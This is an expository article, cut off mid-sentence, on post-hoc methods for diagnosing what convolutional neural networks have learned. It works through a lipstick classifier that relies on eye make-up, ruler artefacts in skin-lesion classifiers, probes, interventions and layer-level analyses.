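# Diagnosing What a Convolutional Neural Network Has Learned: The Families of Post-Hoc Methods Beyond Visualization

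## What a CNN encodes, and why pictures of its features are not enough

A convolutional neural network (CNN) is a program that passes an image through a series of layers of small pattern detectors, whose settings come from training on labelled examples. CNNs sort photographs into categories, locate objects in them and help to read medical scans. Training produces millions of these settings with no description of what they do, so a CNN can give correct answers without anyone knowing which features of the images it relies on. Diagnosing a CNN means measuring or testing what its features encode, which of them drive its output and where they fail.

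### From pixels to a score

Take a photograph of a face and a CNN that estimates whether the person is wearing lipstick. The network receives the photograph as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). Its first layer runs a set of filters over this grid. A filter is a small block of learned weights. At every position it multiplies the pixel values beneath it by its weights, adds up the products together with a constant, and replaces a negative result with zero:

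a = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Here the x are pixel values, the w are the filter's weights and b is the constant. A filter with weights −1, 0 and +1 and no constant gives 0.8 on three neighbouring pixels of brightness 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, and 0 on a patch of even brightness. The filter detects places where the image brightens from left to right, which is one kind of edge.

Each such result is an activation, and the grid of activations that one filter produces across the image is its feature map. The filters of the second layer run over all the first layer's feature maps at once, so they can respond to combinations of edges, and later layers build on these combinations. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) reports that pictures of filters in low layers tend to show stripes, colours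 and textures, while those from high layers show objects or parts of them. A single layer may have hundreds of filters. Researchers call a filter or a neuron a "unit" when they want to explain it.

AlexNet, an early and much-studied CNN, has five convolutional layers of this kind. They are followed by three fully connected layers, in which every neuron takes a weighted sum of all the activations in the previous layer. The last layer outputs one score per label, and in the lipstick case a score above zero means "yes". During training, an algorithm compares the scores with the labels people gave the images and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error.

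Together, a layer's activations form its representation of the image. A layer with 256 filters, each producing a 13 by 13 feature map, turns a photograph into 43,264 numbers, which can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a space with that many dimensions. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article in the online journal Distill, calls this space "activation space", in which each neuron is an axis and a combination of neurons is a direction. Two photographs whose points lie close together usually get similar scores, even if they look different to a person.

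Post-hoc methods examine such a network after training and require no special design, so they work on existing networks, including other people's. But nothing in an ordinary CNN guarantees that its features match anything people have a word for. The alternative is to build interpretability into the network, for example by adding a term to the training objective that pushes each filter towards one object part. *Visual Interpretability for Deep Learning* (Zhang and Zhu, 2018) surveys both approaches.

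### What visualization does

The most direct way to study a unit is to make an image of what it responds to. The usual method, activation maximization, starts from random noise, calculates how changing each pixel would affect the unit's activation, adjusts the pixels slightly to increase that activation, and repeats. Without constraints, this produces high-frequency noise that activates the unit strongly but resembles nothing. Practitioners therefore penalize differences between neighbouring pixels, jitter or rotate the image before each step, or restrict the search to images that a second, generative model can produce. *Feature Visualization* acknowledges that the strongest constraints give the most realistic pictures, but that it can then be unclear what came from the network and what came from the constraint. The technique is still used, for example in *Resolving superposition in AI for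 interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images* (2026), which applies it to features derived from a CNN.

A second family of methods starts from a whole representation and works back to an image. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, reconstructed photographs from their encodings alone and found that several layers retain photographically accurate information. Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, trained a separate network to do the inversion, which recovered colours and rough contours from the higher layers and even from the final class probabilities. Inversion is thus good evidence that information has survived up to a certain layer, but it does not show what later layers do with that information.

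### What the pictures leave open

A picture of a feature does not show how typical its pattern is of the unit's behaviour. Optimization generally yields one extreme example, so patterns that produce, say, 70 percent of the maximum activation never appear in it. A unit may also respond to several unrelated things. *Feature Visualization* describes a unit that responds to cats, foxes and car bodies. It also describes one whose picture suggests the top of a dog's head, although the unit mostly detects fur texture and is also activated by a spoon of similar colour and texture. Borowski and colleagues tested how much such pictures help people predict a feature map's response. Participants saw reference images for the feature map, then picked which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. They were right 82 percent of the time with synthetic reference images and 92 percent with ordinary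 photographs that strongly activate the same feature map, against 50 percent for guessing. The synthetic images therefore helped, but less than photographs that a simple search of the dataset can find. The task was also easy, because the two photographs came from opposite extremes of the activation range.

A more basic doubt is whether the synthetic image and a natural one activate the unit by the same route. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) first showed that the routes can be entirely different. Geirhos and colleagues deliberately added a small circuit to a trained network so that a unit responded to feathers in real photographs while its visualization showed a donut. Manipulating the visualizations for the entire last layer this way lowered accuracy only from 69.1 to 68.7 percent. They also compared activations layer by layer in an unmodified network. Through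 the first two thirds of the layers, the activations for a class's visualization resembled those for real images of that class about as little as the activations for images of unrelated classes did.

Geirhos and colleagues give a mathematical argument for why better-looking pictures would not remove the problem. Suppose a unit's activation lies between f_min and f_max. Guessing the midpoint for every image is never wrong by more than (f_max − f_min)/2. They prove that, for neural networks in general, knowing which images produce the minimum and maximum does not guarantee a smaller error. Stronger assumptions about the unit can help, but a user who treats the network as a black box has no basis for making them. Geirhos and colleagues recommend visualization for exploring a network but advise against using it to confirm a hypothesis.

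Even a faithful picture of a feature shows only what activates a unit. It does not show whether the final score depends on that unit, or whether the pattern is the right one for the task. For example, an eye pattern is expected in a network trained on faces, but it would be questionable as evidence for the label "lipstick".

### The lipstick classifier

This case comes from Zhang, Wang and Zhu (2018), in *Examining CNN Representations With Respect To Dataset Bias*. They trained AlexNet on CelebA, which has more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities, each with 40 yes-or-no labels such as "wearing lipstick". In two of the faces, they masked the mouth or pasted in a different one, and the lipstick score barely changed. Heat maps of the features behind the score highlighted other parts of the face. A method that compares such features across labels revealed the flaw. The classifier was good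 by the usual standard, with an error of 8.1 percent on lipstick against an average of 11.1 percent over all labels.

Two edited faces are only an illustration, but later work with a different network suggests the same thing. In *Attention IoU*, Serianni, Zhu and colleagues (2025) computed maps of the image regions that matter for each label in a ResNet-50, a deeper CNN. The lipstick maps covered the eyes, eyebrows, nose and hair as well as the mouth. Of all the other labels' maps, they overlapped most with those for CelebA's "Male" label, scoring 0.94 on a scale where 1 means identical. Such maps only show where the features are, so two labels can share a region and still depend on different details within it.

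The explanation is in the training data. Park and He (2026), in *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA*, found that across all 202,599 images, the lipstick label correlates at 0.80 with heavy make-up and at −0.79 with "Male". The labels also do not mark where the lipstick is in each photograph. A network that uses make-up around the eyes therefore reduces its training error almost as well as one that uses the mouth.

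Test accuracy cannot expose this if the test images come from the same collection. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 test photographs divide as follows:

| Lips | Eyes | Photographs | Correct answer | Answer from the eyes alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Painted | Made up | 460 | Yes | Yes |
| Painted | Bare | 40 | Yes | No |
| Bare | Made up | 40 | No | Yes |
| Bare | Bare | 460 | No | No |

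A network that looks only at the eyes gets 920 answers right, or 92 percent. A network that looks at the mouth gets the same score if it errs on 80 photographs because the lipstick is pale or the picture is blurred. The 80 photographs in which only the lips or only the eyes are made up would separate the two networks, since the first gets all of them wrong. But to pick out those photographs, a tester must already suspect eye make-up and have labels for it. Splitting the test set by a different label may not be enough. Serianni and colleagues found moderately high accuracy on lipstick even in the worst of the groups they formed with the "Male" label, and they had left out groups with less than 1 percent of the images. A spurious cue, one that accompanies the label without being part of its meaning, does the most damage in such rare combinations.

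### Encoded and used

A network encodes information if one can read it from the activations, and uses that information if changing it changes the output. A network may encode much that it does not use, so the lipstick classifier may still contain information about mouths.

Imagine a tiny network whose last hidden layer has two units. Unit M is 1 when the lips are painted and 0 otherwise; unit E does the same for eye make-up. The lipstick score is

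score = 0 × M + 2 × E − 1

and a positive score means "yes". This network gives the answers in the last column of the table. A probe, meaning a simple classifier trained to read some property from the activations, would recover lipstick from this layer without a single error by reading M. Activation maximization applied to M would probably produce a fine picture of painted lips. Yet setting M to zero in every photograph alters no score, because its weight is zero. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) contains an arithmetical counterpart: a network that adds three numbers, in which one internal value holds the sum of the first two and contributes nothing to the result.

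Another weakness of probes is that they may succeed by picking up something that merely correlates with the property they are meant to detect, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, warns. In the same example, a probe for lipstick trained on unit E alone would reach 92 percent accuracy because the two kinds of make-up go together.

In real CNNs, the two notions differ widely. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on artificial images to classify one property, such as shape, while the others varied independently. Training made the irrelevant properties harder to read, but they could still be read with above-chance accuracy. Even in an untrained AlexNet shown large letters composed of small ones, a probe on the last convolutional layer identified either letter with over 60 percent accuracy,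 where chance was 4.3 percent. Because an untrained network has not learned any task that could use this information, a successful probe is weak evidence about what a network relies on.

It is just as easy to make the reverse error and infer from poor results that a feature is missing. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained a ResNet-50 to tell waterbirds from landbirds using images in which every waterbird appeared on water and every landbird on land. When they tested all combinations of bird and background, accuracy on the worst combination was 38.4 percent. On plain grey backgrounds, the same network reached about 94 percent for the worse of the two bird types. It had encoded the birds well, but they contributed too little to the score to outweigh a misleading background, which shows that use of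 a feature is a matter of degree. Some of this encoding may come from earlier training on a general image collection, although Kirichenko and colleagues report similar results on other datasets without it.

Information can affect the output even when a probe barely detects it. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied a vision transformer, a different type of network that divides the image into patches, trained to count objects. They copied activations from one image's run into another's. In the middle layers, copying an object patch's activations could change the count, although a probe predicted the count from them only poorly. In the final layers, the probe was over 90 percent accurate, but the copying had no effect. The study used one network and simple artificial images, so it does not establish how common this pattern is, but it shows that neither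 high nor low probe accuracy is a reliable measure of influence. To test influence, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, recommend removing or changing the information and checking whether the later computation changes as expected.

Zhang and Zhu sorted the diagnostic work of their time into five directions, and further families of methods have grown up since. The questions they address are these:

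- What information does a layer hold as a whole, and how does it arrange different kinds of images?
- Which concept, if any, does an individual filter respond to?
- Does the network encode a given concept across many filters, and is its output sensitive to that concept?
- Which regions of an image are responsible for a particular prediction?
- How small a change to the image would overturn the prediction, and which training images does it depend on?
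- On what kinds of images does the network fail far more often than its average suggests?
- Does the network rely on a cue that only happens to accompany the label?
- Does the output change as predicted when someone removes or alters the suspected feature?

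## The families of diagnostic methods and how to choose among them

### The five directions of 2018

Zhang and Zhu use "diagnosis" for research that goes beyond making pictures of a CNN's features. They divide it, roughly by their own account, into five directions:

- A global view of the features. In 2014, Szegedy and colleagues explored what individual filters mean, and Yosinski and colleagues analysed how well learned filters transfer to other tasks. A year later, Lu, and separately Aubry and Russell, computed how images of different categories or attributes spread out in the feature space.
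- Image regions that contribute to an output. Grad-CAM, by Selvaraju and colleagues, and LIME, by Ribeiro and colleagues, both mark the regions behind a prediction. Fong and Vedaldi, Zintgraf, Kindermans and Kumar developed related methods. Goyal and Wang did similar work on networks that answer questions about pictures, listing the objects and words that mattered most.
- Vulnerable points in the feature space. Szegedy and Su looked for the smallest disturbance of an image that changes the prediction. Koh and Liang contributed influence functions, which estimate how a prediction depends on individual training images.
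- Refining representations after analysing the feature space. Lakkaraju and colleagues divided a CNN's feature space into thousands of small groups and inspected samples from each, looking for groups that mix different kinds of object. Zhiting Hu and colleagues used logical rules to guide the training of one network by another, for judging the sentiment of texts.
- Discovering biased representations. The only work here is the method that exposed the lipstick classifier. It compares the relations between labels that people expect with those that the CNN's features imply.

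This is a fair record of what researchers were doing at the time, but a poor guide for someone who has a network to check. Zhang and Zhu note that finding image regions resembles visualization, since both produce pictures. However, a visualization explains a unit and applies to any image, whereas a heat map explains one prediction about one image.

Influence functions and adversarial images (images changed very slightly to overturn a prediction) share a heading because one can use influence functions to compute adversarial images. But they serve different purposes. A tester can search for an adversarial image with the network and a photograph, but also needs the training set to trace a prediction back to training images with influence functions. The supplier of a network may not provide that set.

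Four of the five headings describe what researchers find out about a network, and the fifth, refinement, covers what they do after a diagnosis. Any of those findings could lead to a repair. Lakkaraju's method discovers groups of images that the network handles badly, so it belongs closer to the discovery of biased representations than to Hu's method, which improves a new network without identifying flaws in an old one.

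The five directions cover the labelling of filters with human concepts only in a clause about Szegedy's work, and they omit Network Dissection, a 2017 method that compares each filter's responses with outlines of labelled objects and textures. Zhang and Zhu also place methods that convert a trained CNN into a graph or decision tree under a separate subject, "disentangling". One of these methods separates the different object parts that a single filter responds to, such as an animal's head and tail, which would also be useful in a diagnosis.

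### Three other groupings

*Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2022) reviews more than 300 works and groups methods first by the part of the network they explain: weights, neurons, subnetworks or the representations of whole layers. It then separates methods that work during training from post-hoc ones. It uses this order because, in its view, how a technique operates on the network usually matters more than when to an engineer with a particular goal.

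The advantage of this scheme is that it lists the typical hazards of interpreting each part of a network. Many neurons, for example, may be removable without hurting performance, and others may respond to several unrelated things. Someone who has already found a suspicious filter can use this list to see how they might be misreading it. The scheme is less helpful to someone who only suspects that a network relies on the wrong cue, because they have no particular part to start from. It puts filter labelling under neurons, and probes and concept directions under representations, although all three could help investigate that suspicion. Räuker and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme sometimes separates related methods. They also leave out input attribution and adversarial methods, which make up most of two of the 2018 directions, to limit the scope and not because they consider them less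 valuable.

*A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues, 2020) classifies methods along three dimensions. The first is whether a method is passive (post-hoc) or active (built into the architecture or the training). The second is whether it explains by examples, attribution, "hidden semantics" (what neurons or layers stand for) or rules, listed in order of increasing explanatory power. The third is how much the explanation covers, from a single prediction (local) to the whole network (global). The survey classifies influence functions as passive, local and example-based, whereas it mentions adversarial images only as a reason to study networks.

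The ranking by explanatory power is less helpful for diagnosis. A rule is easier to read than a list of training images, but it may describe the network wrongly, while the list may immediately reveal a labelling error. The "attribution" category is also broad. It includes heat maps, which need only one photograph, and TCAV, which needs a collection of photographs showing a chosen concept and tests how sensitive the score for a whole class is to that concept.

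Behzadi-Khormouji and Oramas (2023), in *FICNN*, start by separating two tasks. Interpretation determines what a model has learned, and explanation justifies a particular prediction. Their framework covers only interpretation, so heat maps of single predictions fall outside it. It rates methods on six factors:

- whether the ability to interpret the network comes after training or by design
- whether the method works class by class
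- whether its results carry a meaning that people can name
- how much annotation it requires
- how much of the network it covers
- what form its results take, such as image patches or synthetic images

Methods that give results with a nameable meaning usually require additional annotations. Of the 22 post-hoc methods in the framework's table, six give such results, and four of those six require additional annotations, compared with only one of the other 16. A method can usually name features only if someone has supplied the names. The individual ratings need careful reading, however. The table lists TCAV as independent of annotation because it does not need outlines drawn on the images, but its user still has to collect examples of the concept.

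More recent tools reduce this trade-off. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) describes a system that uses a second model, trained on images and text together, to represent what each neuron responds to. A user can then type "watermark" and retrieve the best-matching neurons. Nobody has to outline watermarks by hand, but the result depends on how well the second model represents the images.

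The groupings place the same methods quite differently:

| Method | Zhang and Zhu | Räuker and colleagues | Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues | Behzadi-Khormouji and Oramas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat maps of a prediction | Image regions | Out of scope | Attribution, mostly local | Out of scope |
| Influence functions | Vulnerable points | Out of scope | Examples, local | Out of scope |
| Adversarial images | Vulnerable points | Out of scope | No category | Out of scope |
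| Labelling filters | Global view, in passing | Neurons | Hidden semantics, global | Mostly across classes, with annotation |
| Concept directions | No category | Representations | Attribution, global | Class by class, without annotation |

### Groupings from 2025 and 2026

*Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) argues that three research communities have been using the same techniques (perturbation, gradients and linear approximation) on different objects. One community assigns responsibility for an output to parts of the input, another to training examples and a third to components of the network. Perturbation, for instance, can mean covering part of a photograph, leaving out a training image or switching off a neuron.

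This grouping puts influence functions with the methods for training data, where a user would look for them. It also makes it easier to compare how much computation the techniques need. The choice is often between a direct test and an estimate that takes less computation. Covering the parts of an image one at a time takes one run of the network per part, whereas a gradient takes one or a few runs in total. The difference is much larger for training data, because leaving out each of 25,000 training images in turn would mean training 25,000 more networks. Influence functions avoid this by estimating the result from gradients, but they rely on mathematical assumptions that deep networks may not satisfy.

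*A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (Wan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) gives each method tags instead of a single place in a tree. The tags record the method's intent (passive or active), object (from one image to the whole model), presentation (such as a score, a heat map or an example) and methodology. The methodology tag is the most useful addition because it separates methods that find associations from those that intervene and those that construct counterfactuals (alternative inputs that show what would have happened otherwise).

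Wan and colleagues suggest that the first three tags largely determine which techniques are feasible. The user still has an important choice among techniques that share those tags. For example, a heat map made from gradients can have the same three tags as one made by covering regions of the image, but only the second involves changing the image. Wan and colleagues' "intervention" class is also wider than a diagnostician needs, because it includes methods that build interpretability in during training, which do not test the network already in use.

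Two groupings from 2026 make less difference to the user. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* compares methods for reverse-engineering vision models by what they study, what constraint they impose and how they sample. This helps identify the biases that a method's design introduces, but not decide which question to ask. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* first separates interpretability by design from post-hoc explanation, then local from global methods. These distinctions are well established, but they put most of the methods a diagnostician could use in the same post-hoc class.

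### Choosing by question

Suppose a hospital has a CNN that sorts close-up photographs of skin lesions into melanoma and benign moles. Some photographs include a ruler that a doctor placed next to the lesion to record its size. If rulers appear with melanomas more often than with moles in the training data, the network may treat a ruler as a sign of cancer.

The suspicion is realistic. Wegley, Hoog and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy*, found ruler marks in 3,445 of the 25,331 images (about 14 percent) in ISIC 2019, a public collection widely used to train such classifiers. But the presence of rulers does not prove that a network uses them. *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?* (2020) reports only modest correlations between malignancy and seven kinds of artefact, including rulers, in two other sets of skin images. Networks trained to detect the artefacts did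 so easily, even with 90 percent of the pixels covered. So a network can easily learn to detect rulers, but how much they help it classify melanoma depends on the training data.

The table below sorts the families by the question each is used to answer and applies each to this case. A "correlational" method measures which things occur together, while a "causal" method changes something and measures the effect on the output.

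| Question | Family | What it needs | What comes out | Evidence | The ruler case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How does a layer arrange different kinds of images? | Whole-layer analysis | Activations for many images | Distances, groups or a map | Correlational | Do photographs with rulers lie together, whatever the diagnosis? |
| What does one filter respond to? | Filter labelling | Feature maps, plus outlined concepts or an image-and-text model | A concept and a match score for each filter | Correlational | Does a filter respond where the rulers are? |
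| Does the network encode a concept across many filters, and is the output sensitive to it? | Probes and concept directions | Activations and images with and without the concept; gradients for sensitivity | Probe accuracy or a sensitivity score | Correlational; for sensitivity, only as good as the direction | Can a probe detect rulers, and does the melanoma score rise along the "ruler" direction? |
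| Which regions are behind this prediction? | Attribution | One image, plus gradients or repeated runs | A heat map | Correlational from gradients; causal for regions actually covered | Is the heat on the ruler or on the lesion? |
| How small a change overturns the prediction? | Adversarial images | Gradients or many runs | An altered image and the size of the change | Causal for that change | Does a slight change to the ruler's marks turn "benign" into "melanoma"? |
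| Which training images does the prediction depend on? | Influence functions | Weights, gradients and training data | A ranking of training images | An estimate of a causal effect | Do melanomas with rulers top the ranking for a false alarm? |
| On what kinds of images does the network fail? | Blind-spot discovery | Test images with correct labels, and usually activations | Groups with high error rates | Correlational | Do benign moles with rulers form such a group? |
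| Does the network rely on a cue that only accompanies the label? | Cue detection | Labels for the cue, or expected relations between labels | A gap in accuracy or an unexpected relation | Usually correlational | Is accuracy lower when rulers appear with moles instead of melanomas? |
| Does the output change when someone alters the suspected feature? | Intervention | Editable images or access to activations | A change in score or accuracy | Causal | Does adding a ruler, or switching off the "ruler" filters, change the diagnosis? |

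Limited access to the model often narrows the choice of method. A hospital that has bought a closed product can still cover regions of an image, edit images and compare error rates, since these tests need only the product's outputs. Someone with access to the weights and activations can also compute gradients, label filters and train probes. Influence functions require the training data as well.

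Existing concept labels can still be a bottleneck. Wegley and colleagues provide outlines of the artefacts in ISIC 2019 but combine hairs and rulers in one mask. A filter that matches this mask well could therefore be a hair detector. A tester would have to separate the two before using the mask to label filters.

Methods that require a named concept are a poor place to start if nobody yet suspects rulers. Heat maps, blind-spot discovery and automatic image descriptions can suggest candidates first. In *S²COPE* (2026), a model for images and text produced phrases such as "green circular patch" for coloured stickers in skin photographs, without being given the artefacts' names. Filtering by these concepts picked out images with artefacts at 95.5 percent precision and 83.4 percent recall. The phrases describe what is in the photographs, not what the CNN has learned, so each is a candidate to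 test on the CNN.

### Why the kind of evidence matters

Gradients are the least obvious case in the evidence column, because they do describe how the network's score responds to a change. But they do so only for a very small change. Suppose the melanoma score depends on how visible the ruler is, with visibility r running from 0 to 1:

score = min(1, 2r)

In a photograph with a fully visible ruler, r and the score are both 1. Fading the ruler slightly does not change the score, so the gradient is zero and a heat map based only on the gradient would not highlight the ruler. Yet removing the ruler would lower the score from 1 to 0. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) classes all gradient-based attribution as associational and notes that the assumptions that would make it causal are rarely stated.

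A heat map can also overstate a classifier's reliance on a feature. *Dermoscopic Dark Corner Artifacts Removal* (2023) cites a 2022 study by Cassidy and colleagues, whose Grad-CAM maps showed skin classifiers frequently focusing on rulers, hair and air pockets. However, *CAMEO* (2026) found that a related method, Grad-CAM++, consistently highlights a ruler in the corner of skin images, and it attributes this to the method's strong response to sharp edges. Some of the heat on a ruler may therefore come from the heat-map method and not from the classifier's reliance on the ruler. Such maps are a good reason to run a further test, but they do not replace it.

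Concept methods have a similar problem. *SkinCon* (2023), a collection of skin images with concept labels from experts, presents probing as a way to find out what a classifier encodes and concept-based explanation as a way to find out what it uses. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, show that this second step can fail by reflecting a correlation in the test photographs rather than anything the network has learned. They trained a CNN on skin images that never contained a particular artificial mark, a microscope lens, so the network could not have learned to rely on it. They then examined the network with sets of photographs in which the correlation between the mark and melanoma rose from 0.30 to 0.94. The importance that a linear probe assigned to the mark rose with the correlation, to as much as 12 percent of the total over all concepts. Scores from two kinds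 of concept direction also stayed high.

Rane and colleagues propose a method that accounts for the other concepts and the diagnosis, and it kept the mark's share below 1 percent in the last two layers. As a simpler precaution, the hospital can choose test photographs in which rulers are equally common among moles and melanomas. This removes one source of false alarms, though a probe would still test only whether the network encodes a concept, not whether it uses it.

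The most direct test is to change the ruler and nothing else. Winkler, Sies and colleagues (2021) did this in *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance*, using a commercially approved CNN trained on more than 150,000 images. They digitally added six kinds of scale bar, from different manufacturers, to separate copies of photographs of 107 benign moles and 23 melanomas. Without scale bars, the CNN correctly classified 87.9 percent of the moles as benign. With four of the six kinds of bar, this fell to between 0 and 43.9 percent. The share of melanomas it detected did not change significantly.

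Because the lesions were the same in every set, the false alarms must have come from the added bars rather than from differences between patients, at least for this product and these designs. Testing a single edited ruler is not enough, because the effect varied by design and a hospital that tested only one of the two other designs might have missed the problem.

Such a test cannot show which features inside the network respond to the bar, or which training images led to that response. Someone who wants to repair the network needs the other families of methods to find out. Räuker and colleagues advise treating the output of interpretability methods as hypotheses and testing their predictions. For instance, if a filter appears to detect rulers, switching it off should reduce the false alarms caused by the added bars.

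## Measuring a layer's features as a whole

Adding a scale bar to a photograph can show that a skin classifier responds to rulers, but not how far into the network information about the ruler persists or how much of a layer's activity it accounts for. To find out, a tester can treat all of a layer's activations as one representation, without guessing which filter is responsible. The tester can then reuse that representation for another task, divide its variation among known causes, train a classifier on it or compare it with another representation.

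### Reusing layers for another task

Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, measured how far each layer's features are tied to the task that the network learned. They randomly divided the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, into two sets of 500. Each set, A and B, had about 645,000 images. They trained one eight-layer CNN of AlexNet's design on each set and then built new networks as follows:

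1. Copy the first n layers of network A and keep their weights fixed.
2. Give the remaining layers random weights.
3. Train only those remaining layers on set B.
4. Compare the accuracy on B with that of the network trained on B from the start, which was 62.5 percent.

If the accuracy does not fall, the copied features are general enough to work for B too. If it falls, the features may be too specialized for A. The drop may also occur because neighbouring layers adapt to each other during training, and the new upper layers fail to relearn a combination that worked.

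The control is to copy the first n layers of network B, keep them fixed and retrain the rest on task B. The copied features were learned on the same task, so any loss must come from the broken co-adaptation. In a made-up example, the original network scores 62 percent, the control 58 and the network with layers from A 55. Of the seven points lost with A's layers, four are due to broken co-adaptation and three to specialized features.

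The actual results varied with the number of layers copied:

| Layers copied | Control (same task) | Transfer to the other task | Main cause of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | No loss | Almost no loss | None |
| 3 | Some loss | Slight loss | Broken co-adaptation |
| 4 or 5 | Largest loss | Clear loss | Broken co-adaptation |
| 6 or 7 | Little loss | Clear loss, about 8 points at layer 7 | Specialized features |

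Without the control, a tester would have concluded that the features of layers 4 and 5 were already highly specialized.

How general a layer appears also depends on the second task. A random split puts similar categories in both sets, with six or seven kinds of cat in each. When Yosinski and colleagues put man-made things in one set and natural things in the other, the loss in accuracy at layer 7 rose to 25 points.

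The copied layers must stay fixed for the test to work. When the researchers let them continue training on B, the loss in accuracy disappeared, and the network scored on average 1.6 points higher than one trained on B alone. Continued training is useful for building a better classifier, but it hides the effect the test is meant to measure.

Poor results can also come from the retraining itself. When the first three or more layers had random, untrained weights, accuracy was close to chance, but the network with three such layers had failed to converge in training. Hermann and Lampinen could identify letters from the activations of the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet, though their task was easier and they had to train only a small classifier on top.

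The test is slow because each value of n requires training new networks. Each network took about nine and a half days to train on 2014 hardware, so there were few repetitions per layer. The control also requires the original training data. A transfer test can show that a layer is specialized, but not what its features respond to.

### Dividing the variation among known factors

Aubry and Russell (2015), in *Understanding deep features with computer-generated imagery*, measured how strongly a layer responds to particular properties of a scene. In photographs these properties tend to change together, since a photograph of a different chair usually also has a different angle, colour and background. They therefore rendered images from 3D models of chairs, cars, sofas, toilets and beds, which let them vary one factor at a time, such as style (which model is shown), viewpoint, colour or lighting.

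Let θ = (θ₁, …, θ_N) be the settings of the N factors in an image, and let F(θ) be the layer's activations for that image minus their average over all images. The contribution of factor k at setting t is an average:

F_k(t) = average of F(θ) over all images in which θ_k = t

The activations are then the sum of these contributions and a residual Δ:

F(θ) = F₁(θ₁) + … + F_N(θ_N) + Δ(θ)

The residual is the part that depends on particular combinations of settings. If the images cover every combination equally, the terms are uncorrelated and their variances add up:

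var(F) = var(F₁) + … + var(F_N) + var(Δ)

The share of factor k is var(F_k) / var(F).

Take a single unit and two styles of chair, each seen from two viewpoints:

| | Viewpoint 1 | Viewpoint 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style A | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Style B | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| Average | 3 | 5 | 4 |

The four responses differ from the overall average of 4 by −3, −1, 1 and 3, so the total variance is (9 + 1 + 1 + 9) / 4 = 5. The style averages differ from 4 by −2 and 2, which gives a variance of 4. The viewpoint averages differ by −1 and 1, which gives 1. Style therefore accounts for 80 percent of the variance and viewpoint for 20 percent, with no residual. If the last response were 11 instead of 7, changing the viewpoint would change the response more for style B than for style A. The shares would then be 64 percent for style and 29 percent for viewpoint, with a residual of 7 percent.

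In AlexNet, the balance changes from layer to layer. The table gives averages over the five kinds of object, with rotation, position and size counted as viewpoint. "Pool5" is the output of the last convolutional stage, and "fc6" and "fc7" are the two fully connected layers after it.

| Share of variance in AlexNet | pool5 | fc6 | fc7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style | 28.2% | 40.3% | 49.4% |
| Viewpoint | 26.4% | 19.4% | 15.6% |
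| Residual | 45.0% | 40.3% | 35.0% |

Later layers thus respond more to the chair's style and less to the viewpoint. The residual also falls, which means the two effects become easier to separate, although a third of the variance in fc7 still depends on the combination of style and viewpoint.

Comparing two networks comes closer to a diagnosis. Places has the same architecture as AlexNet but learned to recognize scenes instead of objects. In an experiment that varied only background colour and style, background colour accounted for 35.1 percent of the variance in fc7 for Places and 14.4 percent for AlexNet. Aubry and Russell suggest that the background is more informative about the type of scene than about the type of object. By the same logic, if background accounted for a large share of the variance in an object classifier, that would be a reason to investigate the classifier.

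Rendered images look artificial, so Aubry and Russell also tested photographs. They matched 1,000 photographs of chairs to rendered views by the similarity of their AlexNet features. The best match was within 20 degrees of the correct orientation for 60 percent of the photographs with pool5 features, but for only 26 percent with fc7 features. This agrees with the finding that viewpoint accounts for a smaller share of the variance in the features of later layers.

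The shares depend on how widely the tester varies each factor. Suppose that style B in the example is more like style A and produces responses of 2 and 4. The unit responds to viewpoint as before, but viewpoint now accounts for 80 percent of the variance and style for 20. Comparing layers or networks on the same images is therefore safer than interpreting a single percentage.

A factor can also account for a large share of a layer's variance without having much influence on the result. *What Do Deep CNNs Learn About Objects?* (2015) used linear classifiers on the last hidden layer of an AlexNet to detect objects, training them on rendered images and testing them on photographs. Training on plain grey objects against a white background gave an average precision of 30.1 percent, slightly better than the 28.9 percent from images with realistic colours and textures. Yet object colour accounted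 for 24 percent of the variance in the same layer, fc7, of Aubry and Russell's AlexNet. The two networks differed in their final training, but the results are compatible because a classifier can give little weight to the directions in which colour varies.

Testers can apply the method to photographs if someone edits them systematically. The skin images with added scale bars are already nearly suitable, since they show the same lesions with and without each type of bar. A tester with access to the layers could calculate how much of the variance comes from the lesion and how much from the bar.

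A network's output scores can show how it arranges its categories, even without controlled images. *Unsupervised Learning on Neural Network Outputs* (Lu, 2015) applied principal and independent component analysis to the scores that GoogLeNet, another CNN, gives to the 1,000 ImageNet categories. This produced components that explain how the scores vary together, and categories with similar components lie close to each other. The nearest neighbours of "Egyptian cat" were other cats, including the tiger and the lynx. Those of "soccer ball" included the football helmet, which is far from it in a dictionary-based measure of meaning. The two may be close because of their round shape or because of a sports field in the background, and the component analysis does not show which. The paper also analysed only the network's final outputs, not a hidden layer.

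### Reading information with linear probes

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced linear probes for CNNs. For a layer with activations h, such a probe calculates

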